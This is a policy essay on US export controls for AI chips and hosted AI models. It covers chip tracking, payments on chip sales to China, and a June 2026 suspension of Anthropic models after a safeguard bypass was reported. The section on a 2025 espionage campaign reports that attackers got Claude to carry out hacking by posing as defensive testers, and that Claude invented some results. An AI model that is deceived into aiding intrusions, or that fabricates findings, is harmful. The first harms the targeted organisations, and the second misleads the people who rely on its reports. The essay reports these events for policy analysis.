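So tracking is an alternative to restricting sales to Malaysia or Indonesia, where the danger is that chips will be moved elsewhere, but a poor one for China, where the danger is how the chips will be used within the country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress makes the same distinction in Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Burga would let chipmakers sell more to countries suspected of smuggling if the chips had approved security features, but would exclude China and Russia because their governments have the means to defeat such features.

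Burga applied the idea to the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers. A company in a high-risk country could have imported 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or about 1,700 if the chips were certified as secure. Those quotas never took effect, but the principle would work with any limit. The chipmaker would have to prove that its security works, for example by paying outsiders to attack it. Without that proof, the lower limit would apply.

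It is fair to put the burden of proof on the chipmaker, because it knows its product best and can meet the burden. Nobody can prove that a buyer will never resell a chip, but a company can show that its chips report their location and that faking a report is expensive. Burga concedes that an owner can easily take a chip offline, but officials would then see that it had stopped reporting its location and know to investigate.

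The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, argues that without location checks BIS has to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. BIS could test that claim by exempting chips that report their location from its November 2026 licence requirement for five countries. An honest Malaysian company could then get the same treatment that American companies in Malaysia already have. BIS has not explained why this would not do enough to prevent smuggling.

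### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips, make chipmakers report possible diversion, and have the Commerce Department study further measures (Washington Examiner, *Pass the Chip Security Act*). A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

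The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, recalls that Nvidia's staff reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

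The Act's effect depends on how the Commerce Department applies it. Under the November draft, the department could accept timed signals, inspections of data centres or a company's own statement about where its chips are. A smuggler would be willing to sign a false statement, so requiring only a statement would add paperwork for honest owners and catch few smugglers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the US that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that shows where each chip is and supplies records for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2% of the AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year, and Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. Still, the announcement weakens the industry's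 claim that tracking can't be done.

### Fears of spying and remote shut-off

Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator held talks with Nvidia in 2025 over concerns that H20s could be tracked and turned off remotely. ITIF thinks compulsory tracking would scare off customers in friendly countries as well, since they might worry about how the US would use it if relations soured. It would instead require buyers in countries such as China to switch on otherwise voluntary location checks as a condition of their licence. This condition is a light burden, but it proves very little for a chip that is meant to be in China.

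If a chip sends only a timed reply, it reveals its rough location and nothing about the work it is doing, so fears of spying are mostly misplaced. Fears of a shut-off are more reasonable, because Burga's proposal would also favour chips that slow down or lose their operating licence if someone moves them to a forbidden country. A foreign customer can't be sure that the US government would use that power only against smugglers.

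Remote shut-off would fix the main weakness of tracking, which is that a smuggled chip keeps working. But it would create a target for hackers, who could disable a hospital's servers if they learned to forge the command. Technology for enforcing limits inside the chip is also less mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own computations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common. A law that required location checks and expressly ruled out remote shut-off would provide most of the near-term benefit and give allies less to fear.

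### Paying for permission

The payments attached to the H20 and H200 differ from other conditions because the government learns nothing about the buyer from them. President Trump said he had told Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", in return for releasing the H20, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump's Unconstitutional Demand to Chipmakers to Fork Over Profits to Uncle Sam*. Nvidia was to pay 15% of its H20 revenue in China. The government never published a rule requiring this, and Nvidia described it to investors only as an "expectation", Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall* reported. Nvidia's licensed H20 sales came to about $60 million, so the 15% share would have been about $9 million.

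The 25% charge on the H200 is more formal. The January 2026 rule requires chips from Taiwan to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and the US government collects the charge as an import tariff when they reach the US. If the tariff applied to all licensed sales in Nvidia's best quarter for them, $2.4 billion, it would raise about $600 million, more than the annual budget requested for BIS.

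Critics object that paying the Treasury doesn't make a dangerous sale safe, and that the government had no ground to refuse a safe one. Christopher Padilla, a former export control official, said the arrangement "seems like bribery or blackmail, or both". Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said it signals to China and US allies that American security principles are "negotiable for the right fee" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025).

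Defenders of the payments can reply that the risk of a sale is a matter of degree. Governments tax petrol instead of banning it, while acknowledging that it does some harm. A chip sale could similarly carry a small risk that is worth accepting if the public gets something in return. The charge would also discourage some sales and give Nvidia a reason to prefer American customers.

This reply answers the dilemma as critics state it, but it doesn't work very well for these payments. Suppose a chip costs $7,500 to make and sells for $30,000, has no other buyer, and would cause an expected $10,000 of harm if sold. Nvidia's shareholders gain $22,500 and the public bears the harm. A 25% charge moves $7,500 from the shareholders to the Treasury, which is fairer, but the country's total gain is still $12,500. If the expected harm were $25,000, the country would lose $2,500 with or without the charge.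 The United States as a whole would then come out ahead only if Chinese buyers paid the charge through higher prices.

A charge meant to cover harm should also depend on how much harm the sale is likely to do, but this one depends on the chip's price, so a games company and a supplier to the army would pay the same. The higher rate for the more powerful chip partly addresses this, but the government has published nothing that connects either rate to an estimate of danger. If Trump was right that the H20 was obsolete, there was little reason to require a licence for it, and the critics' second point applies.

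### Export taxes and licence fees

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". ECRA adds that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* notes that in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, although Congress had approved it and called it a user fee. The Court allows user fees only if they match the service an exporter receives, which a percentage of the price does not.

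The two payments are open to different legal challenges. H20s went straight from Taiwan to China, so the government could argue that nobody exported them "from any State", but no statute authorised the 15% payment. For the H200, the government can cite Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. But to use an import tariff, it had to bring the chips into the United States. They are now exported from American soil, which makes the argument it had for the H20 harder to make.

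According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. It may therefore fall only on chips bound for China, which makes it look like a charge for a licence. The report also gives three points in the tariff's defence: it could in theory apply to some chips that stay in the country, it would not apply to chips made in America and sold to China, and courts have traditionally given Presidents some latitude under Section 232.

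Dong, a former litigator who now works for an advocacy group for safe technology, thinks both payments are plainly illegal. Changji Esquel lost its challenge to BIS because it couldn't point to a specific and mandatory prohibition. Dong argues that the ban on fees is such a prohibition. This seems right, although a judge would still have to decide whether a tariff collected at customs counts as a fee "in connection with" a licence.

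No court had interpreted ECRA's ban on fees by March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the question. In February, the Supreme Court had ruled that a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), does not authorise tariffs. Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) notes that the Court mentioned in passing that the Constitution forbids taxing exports, but also contrasted IEEPA with Section 232, which does authorise duties. Neither point settles whether the chip payments are legal.

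Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two of its shareholders went to court in January 2026, but only to see company records. Dong suggests other plaintiffs, such as American AI developers that face stronger Chinese competition, customers whose chips arrive late, and states that lose tax on Nvidia's profits. Most of them would have to show that the payment caused the sale, and Trump's description of the H20 bargain would help them.

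### Steering chips to American buyers

H200 licences under the January 2026 rule also carry conditions about American supply, and some policymakers want to go further and direct Nvidia's production towards American customers. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Washington Technology that chipmakers need to sell to American companies before selling to countries of concern. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argues in the CSIS commentary on industrial policy that the government should leave such decisions to the market, as it learned to do with transport and telecommunications from the 1970s.

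Howell and Dong disagree partly about whether making more H200s would take capacity from Nvidia's newer chips. Howell says it wouldn't affect the newest generation, Vera Rubin, which uses different production lines, packaging and memory. Dong says it could delay both Rubin and the generation before it, Blackwell, because all three chips come from the same TSMC process. Howell is right that Rubin uses a newer process, but Blackwell's process is closely related to the H200's, so Dong's worry holds for Blackwell. The distinction matters less over a few years, since TSMC and the memory makers can decide which lines to expand.

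Suppose every H200 sold to China did delay an American order. One test of whether a condition serves security is what happens when the shortage ends. If the buyer is dangerous, BIS should refuse the sale even when American warehouses are full. A condition that lets the same buyer have the same chips once American orders are filled protects American customers. The exception is a condition meant to preserve America's general lead, which depends on how much compute each country has. A cap on China's share can do that even after the shortage ends.

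Sending chips to American buyers doesn't necessarily keep them from Chinese developers. If Oracle gets the chips first and rents them to ByteDance, the sale counts as American supply, but a Chinese company still trains its model on them. If the worry is that the armed forces will have to wait for chips, the government already has a narrower tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets it move defence orders to the front of the queue.

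## When the restricted product is an AI model

An AI model is much easier to copy than a chip, but a developer that hosts its model can also withdraw access to it much more easily. The developer runs the model in data centres it controls, and customers send requests over the internet and receive the answers without ever getting the weights. The developer can see what customers ask for and close an account within seconds, which no chipmaker can do with a chip it has sold.

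A customer who has a model's weights no longer needs the developer to run the model. Woodward and Rogoyski say China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on one hard disk, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in just over six hours.

| | Chip | Hosted model | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a foreign user | Days or weeks | Seconds | Hours |
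| Cost of another copy | Thousands of dollars | Only the computing for each request | Almost nothing |
| Can the seller see how customers use it? | No; tracking shows only where it is | Largely | No |
| Can the seller take it back? | No | At once | Never, once the weights are public |

Leaks also weaken a control on weights more than a control on chips. If smugglers divert a tenth of a shipment of chips, restricted buyers still don't get the rest, but a single stolen copy of a model's weights can be copied again and may soon be available to all of them. Suppose a developer stores its weights in 20 foreign data centres, each with an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

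### The control on model weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted the export of model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H200 chips running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed would take about 290 days to perform that many. Most applications to export to countries outside a group of 18 favoured allies would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS argued that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of all of a model's capabilities, and that having the weights makes it easier to remove the safeguards.

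The rule let foreigners use the same models over the internet, so that other countries could benefit without holding the weights. It also let developers publish weights without a licence. An American company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Warsaw, but could have posted them online without one. BIS defended this exemption on the grounds that open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that small companies and safety researchers relied on them. That was a reasonable judgement in January 2025, but the exemption made the control depend on developers choosing not to publish.

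BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download. This exemption resembles the 1979 act's rule on foreign suppliers, and it would have quickly reduced the number of models controlled. In the July 2026 ranking, Kimi K3 trailed only two American models, so the control might have covered just those two. But the exemption relied on general benchmarks, and Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its ranking suggested. The exemption could therefore have covered closed models that were better at hacking than any open one.

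No company ever had to comply with the control on model weights, and Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule removed it from the control list. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a strong objection to controlling published weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the data centres that run it. In June 2026 one company switched off a model worldwide within five hours of receiving an order.

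### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

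Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the government gave it 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. That afternoon the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

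Anthropic objected that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow flaw, and that other models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had similar abilities. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account in a post the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks called what the government had asked for "a reasonable safety request" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

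Both accounts could be true. Anthropic may have refused because it thought the flaw was minor, while officials thought this was not for Anthropic to decide. Nolan (2026) adds in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that officials reportedly suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the flaw. Nobody has published the evidence for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

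On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. So Sacks was right that Anthropic could fix the flaw.

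Anthropic also tested how much the flaw mattered, and says that every model it tried, including weaker ones and a Chinese one, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic showed the report to, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

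### Control by private letter

An is-informed letter binds the company that receives it without any change to the published rules, so BIS can use one to act quickly on a danger those rules don't cover. In August 2022, for example, it used letters to restrict Nvidia's best chips about six weeks before it published the October rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly regular in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular customers, but says the Anthropic letter, which covered more than 95% of the world's population, was unprecedented in its breadth.

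The order also covered foreigners working in the United States. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told ChinaTalk that his administration had generally exempted them from such controls because of the effect on American business. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such an order might require a company that builds a model into its own software to find out which of its staff are foreign and whether any automated system passes their requests to the model.

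S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Is-informed letters do not require formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Those departments review licence applications for even a single shipment, yet Commerce could impose a licence requirement on almost the whole world without their agreement. If graver restrictions call for more evidence, as Dale Nance's principle suggests, the decision to impose that requirement should have had a stricter review than a single licence application.

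Kessler said that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CEPA, a think tank, argues that if officials had secret evidence, they should have released some of it. They could at least have given Anthropic written evidence with the order. A developer knows its model best, so it is reasonable to expect it to show that a flaw is minor, but it can't do so until officials say what they are worried about.

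Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which doesn't obviously justify requiring a licence for a civilian in Denmark. The other is a section of ECRA on emerging technologies essential to national security. It requires the government to identify such technologies through an interagency process with public comment, and to consider their development abroad and whether a control would work. BIS invited comments on AI as a candidate in 2018, which the government can cite in its defence, but that category was very broad, and nothing public shows that officials asked in June whether foreign models already had the same abilities.

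Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also supports a power to block models, objected to ad hoc decisions for much the same reason.

So far, the government has an executive order of 2 June, under which developers may voluntarily give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. On the day of the second letter, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A voluntary process backed by that threat works much like a licensing system, except that no statute specifies what a developer must show or how soon officials must answer.

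### The case for acting first

If a way past a model's safeguards becomes public, thousands of people could use it within hours, long before anyone could hold a hearing. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because officials can stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. This approach works better for hosted models than for chips, because a developer can restore access as quickly as it removed it and is not left with unsold stock.

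Suppose a three-day shutdown costs $150 million and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. If the shutdown is certain to prevent the attack, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1.5%. But if attackers could get most of the same help from other models, so that the shutdown averts only a tenth of the danger, the chance would have to be above 15%. On the Friday evening, officials may not have known which case applied. They would have learned a good deal from a few days of testing.

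Urgency is therefore a good reason to issue a short order, but a poor one for keeping it in force for 18 days. Officials can answer that they were waiting for Anthropic to fix the flaw, but that is persuasive only if the flaw was serious. American judges can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Congress could likewise let BIS suspend a model for a few days on suspicion, then require written evidence and a decision by someone outside the bureau.

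The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A way around the safeguards is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Minsk, but an export control applies only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, every American customer could still have exploited the flaw.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best evidence for controlling access to models came from Anthropic. In November 2025 it disclosed that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to spy on about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical makers and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to do this by describing the work as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. A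 few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also invented some results, so people had to check its work.

A rival's spies had therefore used an American product to attack other countries' companies and governments, without smuggling a chip or stealing any weights. This supports the view that hosted access can be as dangerous as an ordinary export. It is weaker evidence for a licence requirement, because Anthropic already prohibits the use of its products from within China, and people willing to deceive the model about their purpose would presumably also lie about their nationality.

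Anthropic discovered the campaign because it could see how the attackers were using its model. If the attackers had been running open weights on their own chips, no developer would have been monitoring them. The case therefore supports monitoring, customer checks and a duty to report attacks more strongly than it supports a ban on foreign users. It also shows a drawback of driving those users from hosted American models to open ones, where nobody can monitor them.

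### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Someone who uses Fable 5 from Paris sends it text and gets text back, but the model does not move. BIS said in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the Act's sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

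The government's best reply is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. An American engineer who answers a foreign client's questions about missile design is exporting knowledge, even though the client receives only the answers. According to Tech Policy Press, the government treats access to an AI capability in a similar way.

But the engineer needs a licence only to advise the client on controlled subjects. In a blog essay, the Harvard Law Review similarly objects that the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and that BIS has said potential access to technology is not in itself a release. BIS could instead have put the models on its control list. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category that would let BIS publish technical limits for every developer. Listing the models would have taken longer, but other companies would have known which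 rules applied to them.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Courts can still hear that argument under ECRA, though it rarely succeeds. Because the government has since lifted the controls, the court may never have to decide it.

### Whether software is protected speech

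In the 1990s the US government required a licence to post strong encryption software online, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the rules. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publishing. The judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, lacked firm deadlines and did not have to defend refusals in court. The decision isn't binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did.

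Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. BIS told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code even though it also makes a computer do something. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The government could still regulate what the code does, but it would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it, so it would need evidence for both p and e in the rule for weighing refusal.

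Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and follow the idea. But researchers do study and exchange them, so a developer who wanted to publish weights would have a serious argument against a licence requirement. The June letter restricted the use of a service. A speech claim against it would have to be about the model's answers, and the law is unsettled on whether those are protected. A foreign student in Ohio might have the best claim, since people who live in the United States have free speech rights whatever their nationality. The *Bernstein* panel's complaints about discretion and the lack of court review would also apply to the June letter.

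### What allied users lost

Al Carns, a member of Parliament quoted by Nolan, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski say that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. The immediate loss was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* adds that most European users could do the same work with GPT-5.5 or an open model. People who defend computer systems had more reason to complain. In an open letter described in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, leading security experts argued that the order put defenders at a disadvantage even though other models had similar abilities.

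The greater harm may be to trust. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", as Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports. William Reinsch, the former export control official, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls also led buyers of night-vision equipment and communications satellites to look for other suppliers.

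Customers can switch models much faster than they can switch chips. Few countries can build a leading model, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI. But a hospital worried about another shutdown can download an open-weight model, and China now publishes some of the best. The hospital would give up some quality in exchange for a model that the US government can't turn off.

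### Anthropic's two positions

Anthropic wants tight controls on chip sales to China, but it objected when the government controlled Anthropic's own product. Some critics thought the company had brought this on itself. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it.

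The two positions are consistent in principle. Anthropic accepts that governments may restrict dangerous AI products, including its own, and in the same month Amodei proposed a law that would let the US government block a model's release. Anthropic objected to the order's evidence, procedure and breadth. The chip controls are mostly in published rules and aimed mainly at China, while the June order was a private letter that also shut out Canada.

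But the chip controls don't meet Anthropic's standard very well either. BIS does not have to consider public comments before restricting a chip, and it published no estimate of how much the H200 would add to China's military strength. If Anthropic thinks AI developers are owed a fair process based on technical facts, it should want the same for Nvidia. In its 30 June statement, Anthropic asks for rules that apply equally to "frontier model developers", which leaves out chipmakers. Both positions also suit Anthropic's business, so neither is much evidence about the controls.

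Anthropic argued that customers could get similar abilities elsewhere, and Nvidia makes the same argument about Huawei. But Anthropic named several models that had reproduced the reported result, while Huawei can't yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. In both cases, someone other than the seller should check the claim.

The government's positions on chips and models are hard to reconcile. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, pointed out that it favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models. A partial defence is that someone can use a model that is good at hacking to do damage the day they get access to it, whereas a chip buyer needs months to train one. That could explain why officials acted quickly, but not why British hospitals had to lose access to a model while Tencent had American approval for 150,000 AI chips.
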